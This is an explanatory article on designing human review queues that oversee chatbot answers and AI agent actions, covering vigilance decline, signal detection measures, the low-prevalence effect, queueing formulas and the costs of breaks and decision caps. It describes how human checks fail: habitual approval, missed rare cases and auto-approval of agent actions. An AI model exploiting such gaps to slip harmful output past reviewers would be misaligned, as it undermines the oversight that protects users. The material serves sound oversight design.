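# Designing human review queues around the limits of attention: breaks, decision caps, triage and fresh reviewers

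## What a review queue asks of its reviewers

A review queue is a stream of cases that each need a person's decision. Companies set up these queues around AI systems when they do not want software to make the final decision, for instance about a chatbot's answer that might help someone make a weapon, or a payment that an AI agent (a program that carries out multi-step tasks on its own) is about to send. Suppose that a filter flags suspicious answers from a chatbot and one reviewer approves or blocks each of them. Five hundred arrive in an eight-hour day, which leaves a little under a minute for each. Ten are truly bad, so the prevalence, meaning the share of cases in the queue that are truly bad, is 2%. The reviewer's job is to find those ten among 490 answers that should be approved.

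The EU's AI Act makes human oversight one of its main safeguards. But Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that having an overseer does not guarantee reliable oversight, and that long use of AI systems weakens the abilities an overseer needs.

A queue designer can use five measures, which rest on different assumptions about what goes wrong in a reviewer's thinking. Breaks interrupt a long run of cases before attention declines. A decision cap limits how many cases one reviewer may decide in a period, so that neither accumulated effort nor a growing backlog makes people hurry. Triage sorts cases by risk or difficulty before review, so that reviewers can save their attention for doubtful cases. Rotation moves people between tasks to counter monotony and the habit of giving the same answer all day; Mitchell and colleagues include it among the protocols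 they urge organisations that deploy agents to adopt. Finally, the queue can route uncertain cases to a rested reviewer, so that the hardest judgments do not fall to someone at the end of a shift.

### Four things that go by the name of fatigue

Sleepiness is a bodily state that depends on hours awake and the time of day. It can affect a reviewer as much on the first case of a night shift as on the three-hundredth. Sleepy reviewers need sleep, because a ten-minute break from the screen mostly does not help.

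The vigilance decrement is a fall in the detection of rare targets as time on task grows. Time on task is how long, or for how many cases, a reviewer has worked since the last break. The decrement can occur even in someone who slept well. Much of the evidence comes from experiments in which people watched for brief signals. Wolfe (2016), in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, points out that a screener's image stays on the display until the screener chooses to move on. The same holds for a flagged answer in a review queue. A two-second lapse can make someone miss a brief signal, but it only delays a reviewer by two seconds unless the reviewer clicks "approve" during the lapse.

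Decision fatigue is the unconfirmed hypothesis that making many decisions in a row pushes people towards easier or default choices. Which choice is easier depends on the queue. If the hypothesis is correct, a tired reviewer will approve more answers when blocking one requires a written justification, but escalate more when escalation takes one click and a wrong approval brings a reprimand.

Reviewers can approve out of habit without being tired, because people who see prompt after prompt that turns out to be safe stop reading them. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar permission prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure, and the paper warns against mistaking repeated approval for growing trust. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and found that 80 involved automatic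 approval of every action, because the alternative was to answer hundreds of prompts per session. The paper attributes this to decision fatigue, but someone who switches the prompts off before starting work cannot yet be tired of deciding and has instead judged the prompts not worth reading. Small numbers in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) suggest that seeing a failure helps only briefly. People overseeing an agent resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task had come in between.

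### Hits, false alarms and the threshold

Telling these apart in a reviewer's record requires two rates. The hit rate, which medical papers call sensitivity, is the share of bad cases the reviewer catches. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases the reviewer flags. Neither means much alone, since a reviewer who blocks everything catches 100% of the bad cases but also flags 100% of the harmless ones.

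Signal detection theory puts the two together. It supposes that every case leaves the reviewer with some amount of evidence that the case is bad. Bad cases produce more of it on average, but there is scatter in both groups, so the two bell curves overlap. The reviewer flags whatever exceeds a decision threshold, which papers call the criterion. Discrimination, written d′ and read "d-prime", is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019), in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, give the usual formula:

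d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z turns a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(90%) is 1.28.

Say the reviewer starts with 90% hits and 10% false alarms. Then d′ is 1.28 − (−1.28), or about 2.56. Some hours later the same reviewer has 80% hits and 4.3% false alarms, which gives 0.84 − (−1.72), again about 2.56. The threshold has moved and the ability to tell good from bad has not. The usual measure of the threshold, c, is minus half the sum of the two z values, and it has gone from 0 to 0.44, with higher numbers meaning that the reviewer wants more evidence before flagging. If each pair of rates held for a full day of 500 cases, the results would be these:

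| | At the start | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Bad answers caught, of 10 | 9 | 8 |
| Harmless answers blocked, of 490 | 49 | 21 |
| Correct decisions, of all 500 | 90% | 95% |
| Discrimination (d′) | 2.56 | 2.56 |
| Threshold (c) | 0 | 0.44 |

A manager who tracks only one measure will misread this change. The share of correct decisions rises even though misses have doubled, while the lower hit rate makes the reviewer seem to be getting worse at the job. Whether the change is harmful depends on how the damage from one more missed answer compares with the benefit of 28 fewer wrongful blocks.

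By contrast, a reviewer whose hits fall to 80% while false alarms stay at 10% has become worse at the job, with d′ dropping to about 2.12. If the cause is waning attention, a break is worth trying. It is much less clear why a break would undo a shift in the threshold, especially one that comes from habit or from the rarity of bad cases. A reviewer who has come to expect that everything in the queue is fine will probably still expect it after a break, because the queue has not changed.

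However, the formula assumes that the two bell curves are equally wide, and they may not be. When Sterchi and colleagues had 31 airport security officers inspect X-ray images and told them to flag more readily, d′ went down, although only the officers' willingness to flag should have changed. A possible reason is that prohibited items vary a great deal in how hard they are to detect, which widens their curve. Sterchi and colleagues recommend also reporting a related measure, d<sub>a</sub>, which allows for unequal widths through a slope parameter. In a second experiment, with 124 officers, they estimated that parameter at about 0.5. With that value, the worked example now shows a modest loss of discrimination, with d<sub>a</sub> falling from 2.43 to 2.15. Dangerous chatbot answers surely vary in difficulty too, so an unchanged d′ in a working queue is good evidence, but not proof, that discrimination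 is unchanged.

### Why rare cases slip through

The best-documented cause of a moving threshold is the prevalence of targets. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), ordinary volunteers looked for tools in pictures of overlapping objects. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when one picture in a hundred did. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. It has since appeared in many other tasks, and *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* lists letter searches, driving hazards, baggage images and mammograms among them.

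Wolfe and a larger group followed up in 2007 with images closer to airport X-rays. *The impact of relative prevalence on dual-target search for threat items* (Godwin, Menneer and colleagues, 2010) describes one of their experiments, in which people looked for several kinds of target at once, with prevalences from 1% to 50%. The rarer the kind, the more of it they missed. The group also tried seven remedies. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that neither forcing people to slow down nor having two people search together helped. The only remedy that raised detection was adding bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, among the stretches of rare ones, and it also raised false alarms.

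It is less clear exactly what goes wrong. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, repeated the experiment with twenty young adults, who viewed 1,400 displays each. Those who could not correct their first answer missed 10% of targets at 50% prevalence, 19% at 10% and 31% at 2%. Their false alarms fell from 0.70% to 0.22% to 0.06%. These averages give a d′ of about 3.7 at every prevalence level, as in the worked example. The program prompted people to take a break after every 200 displays, roughly every eleven minutes, and the instructions strongly encouraged them to do so. The effect persisted despite the breaks, but there was no group without them, so the experiment cannot show whether rest reduced it.

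The other half of the participants had a key for reversing their previous answer. They missed 4%, 10% and 10% of targets, with no reliable effect of prevalence. Fleck and Mitroff concluded that people had often seen the target but pressed "absent" out of habit. An apparent shift in decision threshold can therefore be the result of people responding before they have finished judging. An undo button is easy to add to a review tool, but it is unlikely to be enough for difficult material. Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe reported in 2009 that the prevalence effect persisted when people searching realistic baggage for guns and knives could call the image back. Godwin and colleagues used another method to keep either key from becoming habitual. They included a target in half of all trials but made one kind of threat nine times as common as the other. Prevalence still affected how well people detected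 each kind.

An AI review queue may hold plenty of spam and almost no weapons instructions, so the overall prevalence of violations can be high while the category that matters most is extremely rare. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, reports that in a study by Mitroff and Biggs, players hunting for illegal items spotted 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time and 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

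Professionals also miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 100 mammograms with known answers, half of them showing cancer, to a hospital breast screening service's regular workload over nine months. (These are called seeded test cases; airports do something similar with fictional threats, under the name threat image projection.) At a prevalence of about 1%, the radiologists missed 30% of the planted cancers. Six of them later read the whole set in a laboratory, where half the cases were cancers, and missed 12%. They read it in a single sitting of about three hours, which is evidence against time on task being the main problem. False positives were 20% in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, a difference that could be due to chance. These rates imply a d′ of about 1.4 in the clinic and 1.8 in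 the laboratory, so a change in threshold may not fully explain the difference in misses. But fifty cancers is a small sample, and the two settings differed in more than prevalence.

Most of the evidence supports the low-prevalence effect. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that low prevalence raised the threshold by 1.80 standard deviations, a very large effect. The change in d′ was indistinguishable from zero, and expertise made no reliable difference. The true shift in threshold may be smaller, because smaller studies reported more extreme results and more than half of the eligible comparisons lacked usable data. However, *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no rise in misses for rare lesions, even among novices, possibly because the task was easy.

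The same analysis found a larger shift in experiments that told people after every trial whether they had been right. Few working queues do that, so laboratory figures probably overstate the problem for them. Caruso and colleagues also describe the opposite shift in classification tasks without feedback, where people widen the category and begin to flag milder cases as clear examples become rare. Deciding whether a chatbot's answer is dangerous resembles classification at least as much as it resembles searching a suitcase for a knife. A reviewer in a quiet queue might therefore become stricter over the weeks, and a designer who assumes that reviewers become more lenient could make the problem worse.

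Reviewers can miss many rare cases even without feedback if they know how rare those cases are. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) reanalysed an experiment in which students sorted images of blood cells into cancerous and harmless. The students received no feedback in the main part, but they knew beforehand what proportion of the cells was cancerous. When that proportion was 10%, they missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells. Taking a majority vote did not help, because the students all leaned towards "harmless". If each of three reviewers independently has a chance p of being right about a bad case, the majority is right with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p), which is lower than p whenever p is below one half. In the experiment, majorities of seven students missed more cancerous cells than a single student did on average.

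Some recent evidence suggests that attention does matter here. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, measured how often the minds of 60 people wandered as they searched at 10% or 50% prevalence, and they attribute most misses of rare targets to that wandering. If they are right, people miss rare targets partly because rarity lets their minds wander, and a well-timed break could prevent some misses that would be unavoidable if the decision threshold were their only cause.

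## The arithmetic of breaks, caps and quality checks

Breaks and caps take up reviewers' time whether or not they improve judgment, and a designer can calculate in advance how much time they take. For example, a queue that receives 1,200 cases a day, each needing three minutes, requires 60 hours of work. A reviewer who spent all 480 minutes of an eight-hour shift reviewing would decide 160 cases, so the queue would need 7.5 reviewers.

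If everyone takes ten minutes off after every 20 minutes of reviewing, similar to the 20-minute limit for airport baggage screeners, reviewing fills two thirds of the shift. Each person then decides about 107 cases, and the queue needs 11.25 people. Capping each person at 80 decisions raises that to 15 people. For comparison, US rules limit people who screen cervical smears to 100 slides a day. The cap leaves each reviewer four hours free, so how much it adds to staffing costs depends on whether there is other useful work to do.

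These figures assume that a case is finished once someone has decided it. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, argue that organisations should count all the human attention a case takes, including later repairs. If one decision in ten comes back as an appeal or a correction that takes 15 minutes, the average case takes 4.5 minutes instead of three. The queue then needs 11.25 people, not counting cover for breaks.

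### Slack for uneven arrivals

A team of 7.5 would be enough only if cases arrived at regular intervals. *QUEST* (2021), a simulator for content moderation queues, defines utilisation as the share of their available time that reviewers spend handling cases. At 100% utilisation, reviewers have no spare time to catch up after a burst of arrivals.

The simplest model has one reviewer, who finishes μ cases an hour on average while λ arrive. The average time a case spends in the system, including the review itself, is

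W = 1/(μ − λ)

With 16 arrivals an hour and a reviewer who can handle 20, W is 15 minutes. If the reviewer's speed drops to 18 an hour, W is 30 minutes. This 10% loss of speed doubles the delay because it halves the spare capacity, from four cases an hour to two. Six minutes of rest in every hour would cause that loss. The 20-minutes-on, ten-off schedule would reduce the reviewer to 13.3 cases an hour, which is below the arrival rate, so the backlog would grow all day and the formula would no longer apply.

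The formula gives long-run averages. It assumes that cases arrive independently at a steady average rate, that the reviewer takes them in order, that nobody withdraws a case, and that the reviewer's speed does not depend on the length of the queue. It also assumes that case lengths follow an exponential distribution, in which most cases are short and a few are long. Treating a rest as slightly slower work is a further approximation.

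Bartolucci and Vivo use a more general formula for the wait before review starts, which allows for other spreads:

W<sub>q</sub> = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + c²)/2 × m

Here ρ is utilisation, m is the average time per case, and c² is the variance of case times divided by m². At 80% utilisation and three minutes a case, the wait is 12 minutes under the exponential assumption, where c² is 1. It would be six minutes if all cases took equally long, and 30 minutes if c² were 4, as could happen with a few long investigations among many quick approvals.

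Cases are decided much faster when reviewers share one queue than when each has a separate one. *SARC* (2026), a framework for governing AI agents, applies the standard formula for several servers (Erlang C) to cases that agents escalate to people. If the 1,200 cases arrive during a single shift, at 150 an hour, the formula gives an average wait of 4.8 minutes with eight reviewers at their desks, one minute with nine and 22 seconds with ten. If nine reviewers each had a separate queue, a case would take 18 minutes on average from arrival to decision, compared with four when they share one. *Group versus Individual Review Requests* (2026), a study of code review at Mozilla, notes that earlier research links separate queues to a stronger sense of ownership, but also to uneven workloads and abandoned tasks.

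Nine reviewers at their desks means a utilisation of 83%. Keeping nine there throughout the shift requires a larger team when people take breaks or stop at a cap:

| Rule | Most decisions per person | People needed at 100% utilisation | People needed to keep nine reviewing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No breaks | 160 | 7.5 | 9 |
| Ten minutes off after every 20 | 107 | 11.25 | 13.5 |
| Cap of 80 decisions | 80 | 15 | 18 |

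This slack covers only random variation around a steady rate. If most cases arrive after lunch, the roster has to schedule more reviewers then, and staggered breaks matter more than the daily total.

### People change speed when the queue grows

Reviewers' speed varies, although these formulas treat it as fixed. Kc and Terwiesch (2009), in *The Impact of Work Load on Service Time and Patient Safety*, analysed 17,000 patient transports and the stays of 2,740 heart-surgery patients at a US teaching hospital. Porters moved patients about 3% faster when load, meaning the fraction of porters who were busy, rose by 20%. But after four hours with load ten percentage points above the shift's average, they took about 0.9% longer. Similarly, surgical patients' stays were about 20% shorter when the unit's load rose by 10%, but about 2% longer after a week of load one percentage point above normal.

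Patients admitted after an overloaded week were also more likely to die in hospital. Kc and Terwiesch's model implies that after a week with load ten points above normal, the death rate is about 2.2 percentage points higher, against an average of 6.8%. Load during the patient's own stay had no significant effect on deaths in hospital. These are correlations, and a hospital stay is very different from a three-minute decision. The hospital kept no record of errors by porters, whose job was simpler, so we can't tell whether they made more errors when they worked faster. Kc and Terwiesch suggested testing the effect of load on quality in airport baggage screening.

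In *Past the Point of Speeding Up*, Berry Jaeker and Tucker (2017) found that patients' stays at other hospitals lengthened as wards filled, shortened as staff discharged patients early, then lengthened again above 93% occupancy. They estimate that bringing in flexible staff at busy times could have saved the hospitals up to $138 million over 23 months.

*Load Effect on Service Times* (Delasay, Ingolfsson and colleagues, 2018) reviews findings on how load affects speed and concludes, "It depends". In one study it discusses, call-centre agents worked more slowly the more calls they had answered since their last long gap, which suggests that a break might restore some speed. In another, people on a laboratory assembly line worked more slowly for a while after an unplanned pause, so a ten-minute break may lose more than ten minutes of work.

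In *What's in a Queue?*, Kagan (2026) tested how seeing the queue affects online workers filling grocery orders. Those who could see it worked about 20% faster just after a new order appeared. But their overall speed and errors were nearly the same as those of another group who saw neither the queue nor the arrival alerts, which suggests that people offset their bursts of speed by working more slowly in quiet stretches. The sessions lasted about half an hour, too short to show what happens over a shift.

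Speeding up is riskier in review than in portering, because a reviewer can finish a case sooner by looking at less of it. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, the rational response to a longer queue is to let more low-risk and medium-risk outputs through unchecked, because each minute of checking delays more cases. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern at a software company that had told its engineers to double their output with AI. The number of code changes per reviewer doubled. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, while approvals without comment roughly doubled and the share of changes reviewed by any person fell from 89% to 68%.

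The share of changes that engineers later reversed did not rise, so the lighter review may have done little harm. But the company had also expanded automated review from about 19% of changes to 84%, and the reversal rate leaves out defects that nobody has noticed. In radiology, *The ins and outs of errors in oncology imaging* cites an estimate that doubling the reading rate raises the risk of overlooking something by 25%. At that rate, a reviewer who misses 10% of bad cases would miss 12.5%.

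Anyone who times reviewers during a busy hour will overestimate the pace they can sustain. Delasay Sorkhab (2014), in *Essays on Queueing Systems*, used a model and simulations to show that staffing plans that ignore changes in working speed can become unstable or swing back and forth.

### When a break pays

The number of misses that a break prevents is the number of cases it affects, times the prevalence, times the gain in hit rate. Suppose that a ten-minute break raises the hit rate by five percentage points over the next 20 cases, or one hour of work, and that 1% of cases are bad:

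20 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.01

One avoided miss therefore takes 100 breaks, or about 17 reviewer-hours. If an hour of a reviewer's time costs $40 (an assumed figure), the breaks pay for themselves when a miss does more than $667 of damage. The threshold moves in inverse proportion to prevalence:

| Prevalence | Breaks per avoided miss | Reviewer-hours | Damage per miss at which breaks pay |
|---|---|---|---|
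| 10% | 10 | 1.7 | $67 |
| 1% | 100 | 17 | $667 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 167 | $6,667 |

At 1% prevalence, breaks on these terms would be well worth their cost in a queue of $10,000 transfers but not in a queue of $50 refunds. More frequent breaks are harder to justify. If reviewers take ten minutes off after every 20 minutes of work, they review fewer than seven cases between breaks, so with the same five-point gain it takes 300 breaks, or 50 hours of break time, to avoid one miss. The gain would have to be about 15 points to match the hourly schedule.

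Seventeen hours for one miss may be less time than it would take to find one by rechecking randomly chosen approvals. Reviewers could recheck 333 approvals in those seventeen hours. If reviewers catch 85% of bad cases and wrongly flag 10% of harmless ones, those approvals would contain about 0.56 bad cases on average, and a second reviewer of the same ability would find about half a case. The second reviewer would find even fewer if both people tended to miss the same things.

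Counting false alarms can completely change the result. Of the 20 cases after a break, 19.8 are harmless on average, so a one-percentage-point fall in the false alarm rate prevents about 0.2 wrongful blocks, 20 times the number of misses avoided. If the break only makes reviewers readier to flag, wrongful blocks increase instead. At this prevalence, moving the reviewer in the earlier worked example from 80% hits and 4.3% false alarms back to 90% and 10% would produce about 56 extra wrongful blocks for every extra hit.

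### How many test cases it takes to see a decline

The five-point gain is an assumption, and checking it in a working queue takes far more data than most managers would guess. Seeded test cases are the direct way to measure hit rates. To compare two periods with the usual standards (a 5% risk of a false positive and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference), the number of bad seeds needed in each period is roughly

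n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

For a fall from 90% to 85%, this gives about 680 seeds in each period. With one seed in every 50 cases, that means 34,000 decisions per period, or 28 days of the whole team's work.

The most important comparison for breaks, between the first and last hours of a shift, takes even longer. If everyone works the same shift, each of those hours contains about 150 decisions and three seeds a day, so collecting 680 seeds for each hour takes about 227 working days. Measuring one reviewer's decline across the shift would take years. A manager who finds no difference after 100 seeds in each period has learned little, because the margin of error is about nine points either way. Large declines can be detected much sooner. About 60 seeds in each period are enough to detect a fall from 90% to 70%, and collecting 60 takes two and a half days when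 comparing one stretch of days with another.

Planting seeds more often shortens the test but changes what it measures. At one seed in every ten cases, 680 seeds need only 6,800 decisions, but they raise the share of bad cases that reviewers see from 1% to about 11%. Because of the prevalence effect, the measured hit rate would probably be too high. Even one seed in 50 roughly triples the prevalence. Keeping the seeding rate steady at least makes the two periods comparable.

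Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, advise organisations to track seeded errors, approvals per hour, the time reviewers spend on each case and how often they override the AI. The last three measures use every case in the queue, so they show a change much sooner, but none shows whether the decisions were right. Reid and colleagues also suggest having people judge past cases with ample time and comparing their answers with what reviewers catch at normal load. That would show the effect of time pressure, provided the slower judgments are more accurate.

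### When every reviewer has reached the cap

A team that caps decisions needs a rule for leftover cases. Fifteen people with a daily cap of 80 can decide at most 1,200 cases, so if an average of 1,200 arrive each day, about half of all days will end with some undecided. Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum load for each reviewer and risk level, but leave the number to the organisation. They say that when load exceeds the maximum, the organisation must slow the system down, pause low-priority agents or add reviewers.

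Whether a cap counts cases or hours also matters. Eighty cases take four hours at three minutes each, but six hours and 40 minutes if a harder batch averages five. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a proposal for controlling AI output in fields where errors are costly, limits total review hours instead. It also provides a second route, through identity verification, for submissions above a limit, and notes that a second queue will form there if the route doesn't have enough capacity.

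If 1,500 cases arrive one day and 300 are left over, those 300 can wait, but a team whose daily limit equals its average intake will never reliably work off the backlog. Eighteen people could decide 1,440 of the cases that day and the other 60 the next. Whoever writes a rule that makes cases wait must also decide what happens to them in the meantime. Holding a chatbot's answer for review blocks it for the user, while a social media post that stays up during the wait is already released. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (2024) treats this as a trade-off for software to manage, weighing the harm from posts that nobody reviews against the delay from sending more of them to people.

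Calling in extra staff keeps the cap in place and still gets the 300 cases reviewed. The work takes 15 hours, which requires four more people under the same cap, and they must be trained and available at short notice. Asking the existing team to stay late would remove the cap on the days when it matters most.

If 300 cases are left unreviewed and 1% are bad, blocking them all by default would stop three bad cases and 297 harmless ones. Leaving aside the harm from delay, blocking is better than releasing them all if one bad case does more damage than 99 wrongful blocks, so the better default can differ between categories within one queue. *SARC* lists default denial among its responses to overload, along with more staff, fewer escalations and a permanent ban on the type of action concerned.

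US law on gun sales has an explicit rule for releasing unreviewed cases. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, a dealer may hand over a gun after three business days if the FBI's background check has not produced a denial, and the FBI keeps working on the case. *Promulgate a regulation requiring maintenance of all incomplete background check records* (2020), from the gun-control group Giffords, reports that 261,312 checks went past the deadline in 2019. That year the FBI sent the federal firearms agency 2,898 cases in which a gun had to be retrieved from a buyer who should have been refused, according to *Fast Facts* (2021) from NSSF, the firearms industry's trade association. Dealers may choose to wait longer, so these figures do not give the error rate among guns released without an answer. The Department of Justice notes that the wait can now extend to ten business days for some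 buyers under 21, in effect a separate overflow rule for a group that lawmakers consider riskier. It is possible to retrieve a gun or a published post, but not a chatbot's dangerous answer once a user has read it.

From 2009 to 2014, U.S. Bank limited the number of money-laundering alerts from its monitoring software according to how many staff it had, and did not tell its regulator (U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, 2018, *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against U.S. Bancorp*). No backlog appeared because the excess transactions never became alerts. When the bank tested samples from outside the limits, it regularly found that it should have reported more than 25% of them, and as many as 80%. It then stopped the tests. A later analysis of six months produced 24,179 more alerts and 2,121 reports of suspicious activity, and the bank's parent company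 agreed to a $528 million penalty. FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime unit, also penalised a bank official personally, noting that the banking regulator had warned U.S. Bank several times about basing caps on the size of its staff.

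## Laboratory experiments and the theories they test

In 1943 the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why radar operators on anti-submarine patrols missed more U-boats the longer they watched. Mackworth reproduced the job in a laboratory with the clock test, published in 1948. Observers watched a pointer move round a blank white face in regular steps and had to report its occasional double jumps. The National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that detections fell by about 10% after the first half-hour of a two-hour watch, then declined more slowly. Mackworth found that short breaks restored performance, and recommended watches of 30 minutes.

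Many later experiments produced a similar curve. The decline was usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15. According to Buser (2023), in *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, the European rule that baggage screeners may inspect images for only 20 minutes at a time probably comes from such findings, because almost nobody had measured how screeners themselves perform over time. The curve is an average. Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, note that individual records rarely follow it closely, so a break that suits the average reviewer will come too late for some people and needlessly early for others.

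The signals in Mackworth's clock test were fleeting, unlike the cases in a review queue. His observers also responded only when they saw a target, whereas a reviewer has to enter a decision on every case, including the harmless ones.

### Why detection might fall

Psychologists still disagree about why people get worse at watching, and their explanations favour different remedies.

The most popular explanation among vigilance researchers is depletion. Watching is hard work and uses up a limited supply of mental resources, which only rest replenishes. The main rival is under-stimulation, in which monotony leads people to do the task mindlessly while their thoughts wander. Grier (2003) tested the rival account by collecting ratings of workload and stress for two versions of a task. One was traditional, and the other made responding routine by having observers press a button for every ordinary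 event and hold back only for the rare target. If mindlessness caused the decline in performance, people should find such work undemanding. They found both versions effortful and stressful, which fits depletion better. But boring work can also be tiring, so high ratings do not rule out boredom as a cause.

In most vigilance tasks, people who start to miss targets also respond more slowly, but in X-ray screening and industrial inspection they respond faster. Rubinstein (2020) investigated this difference in *Divergent response-time patterns in vigilance decrement tasks*. Three experiments ruled out two obvious explanations, whether the task involves searching and whether the computer sets the pace. The difference depended mostly on how people had to respond to the presence and absence of a target. Rubinstein concluded that people strategically withdraw attention from a task that offers little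 reward, and called this the dynamic-allocation resource theory. It applies naturally to a review queue, where reviewers can save effort by clicking "approve" early to end a case, a shortcut that observers watching Mackworth's clock did not have.

In the opportunity-cost theory, the decline is also a change in priorities. Brosowsky (2020) explains that time spent on one task is time taken from others, and this loss grows as the task goes on. Once the alternatives seem more valuable, people feel effort and boredom, and their attention moves to something else, such as planning the evening. According to a related proposal, resource control, mental capacity stays constant but people's control over it weakens, so more of it goes to daydreaming. *A vigilance decrement comes along with an executive control decrement* found that vigilance and executive control declined together, although Hemmerich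 and colleagues describe the correlation as relatively small.

These are theories of attention in general, so what they imply for review work is partly a matter of inference:

| Explanation | Breaks | Decision cap | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depletion | Restore performance if people really rest | Helps if people stop before their resources run low | Helps if the new task draws on different abilities |
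| Under-stimulation | Help by interrupting the monotony, though an interesting activity should work as well as rest | Helps only by shortening the monotony | Should help a great deal |
| Strategic saving of effort | Have little lasting effect, because careful checking pays no better afterwards | Has little effect and may do harm | Helps if careful checking pays better in the new task |
| Opportunity cost | Help if people can do what they have been putting off | Helps by freeing time for other things | Helps if the new task is more rewarding |

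A cap of 80 decisions a day could do harm if reviewers may go home once they reach it, because they can then finish earlier by approving cases hastily. A limit on hours does not create this incentive.

Rewards and feedback can be used to test the theories because neither provides rest. *Anticipation of Monetary Reward Can Attenuate the Vigilance Decrement* reports that the prospect of money can reduce the decline in vigilance, which is hard to explain by depletion alone. However, Hemmerich and colleagues note that rewards have improved performance only in brief bursts.

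Robison, Flores and Rudd (2026) tested periodic feedback in *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement*. Students watched characters flash about once a second and pressed a key for a zero but not for a D. Every 90 characters the task stopped for ten seconds, and half the students saw their accuracy on the 90 they had just finished. Among 595 students who worked for nine minutes, the ability to tell zeros from Ds fell by 0.60 standard deviations without feedback and hardly at all with it. Part of that difference came from a jump in performance after the first feedback screen. In an 18-minute version with 99 students, it fell by 1.09 standard deviations without feedback and 0.40 with it.

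A third experiment, with 281 students at another university, found no benefit from feedback. These students were better at the task, so feedback may have had less to correct. The first two results still suggest that some of the decline comes from how people allocate their attention, and that telling reviewers how they are doing could be an easy addition to breaks. In those two experiments, students who had the same ten-second pauses without feedback still got worse, so the pauses alone did not prevent the decline.

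### Threshold, discrimination or lapses

The National Academies' chapter found that in a substantial number of experiments people raised their threshold for reporting a target, perhaps because they had learned how rare targets were, but did not get worse at telling targets from other events. That ability seemed to decline only in very demanding tasks, with faint signals, a fast pace or a load on memory.

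More recent work adds lapses, moments when someone responds without taking in the case at all. Researchers separate the three by plotting how often people report a target against the target's strength. A higher threshold shifts this curve towards stronger targets, and a loss of discrimination makes it less steep. Lapses lower the top of the curve, because an inattentive person misses even obvious targets.

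McCarley and Yamani (2021), in *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement*, used this method to compare the first and last parts of a task performed by 99 young adults and found evidence of all three changes. But when *Changes in Response Criterion and Lapse Rate as General Mechanisms* applied the same analysis to data from 553 people, it identified threshold shifts and lapses as the general causes. *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement* used 40 trials a minute in moving visual noise to provoke a loss of discrimination, but found decisive evidence against such a loss. It also attributed an earlier report of one to a badly specified model.

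*Target Probability, Response Demands, and the Vigilance Decrement* gives contrary evidence. In its experiment, 56 people watched a stream of images and responded when one stayed up for 1.2 seconds instead of 0.8. Their hit rate and d′ both fell over time, and their threshold rose. However, when d′ is calculated from hits and false alarms, lapses can lower it just as poorer judgment can. If the reviewer with 90% hits and 10% false alarms, whose d′ is 2.56, starts approving one case in ten without reading it, hits fall to 81%, false alarms to 9% and d′ to 2.22. A manager would conclude that the reviewer had become worse at judging cases, although they still judge the cases they read as well as before.

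Breaks seem more likely to help with lapses of attention than with a raised threshold for flagging. Adding a few very obvious test cases to the queue would help to tell the two apart, because a reviewer who has become more cautious about flagging will still catch nearly all of them, while one who has stopped reading will miss them about as often as subtle ones.

### Baggage images, with and without breaks

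Experiments with baggage images come closer to review work, since the image stays on the screen and every bag needs an answer. In *Temporal effects in a security inspection task* (Ghylin, Drury and colleagues, 2007), certified airport screeners inspected X-ray images for four hours or until they had seen 1,000. Their hit rate and false alarm rate both fell between the first hour and the fourth. They were still as able to tell threats from harmless items, but had become less willing to report a threat. They also decided faster after the first hour and spent less of their time actively searching each image.

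This shorter search suggests that the threshold can change because people stop early, as well as because they demand more evidence. Someone who examines half a suitcase finds fewer weapons and fewer harmless objects that look like weapons. A reviewer who reads only the first paragraphs of long chatbot answers could produce the same pattern. Ghylin and colleagues compared whole hours, so their results cannot show whether the change began after ten minutes or fifty.

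In *Time on Task Effects During Interactive Visual Search*, Godwin, Liversedge and colleagues ran two experiments with a total of 695 people. Some searched fixed views of bags, while others could rotate and zoom into the images, as newer airport scanners allow. The interactive version made people slower and more accurate. In both versions, people became faster and more willing to answer "absent" as the session went on, and the researchers found no sign that this change differed between the two. A better review tool may therefore improve decisions throughout the day without stopping reviewers from drifting towards quick approvals.

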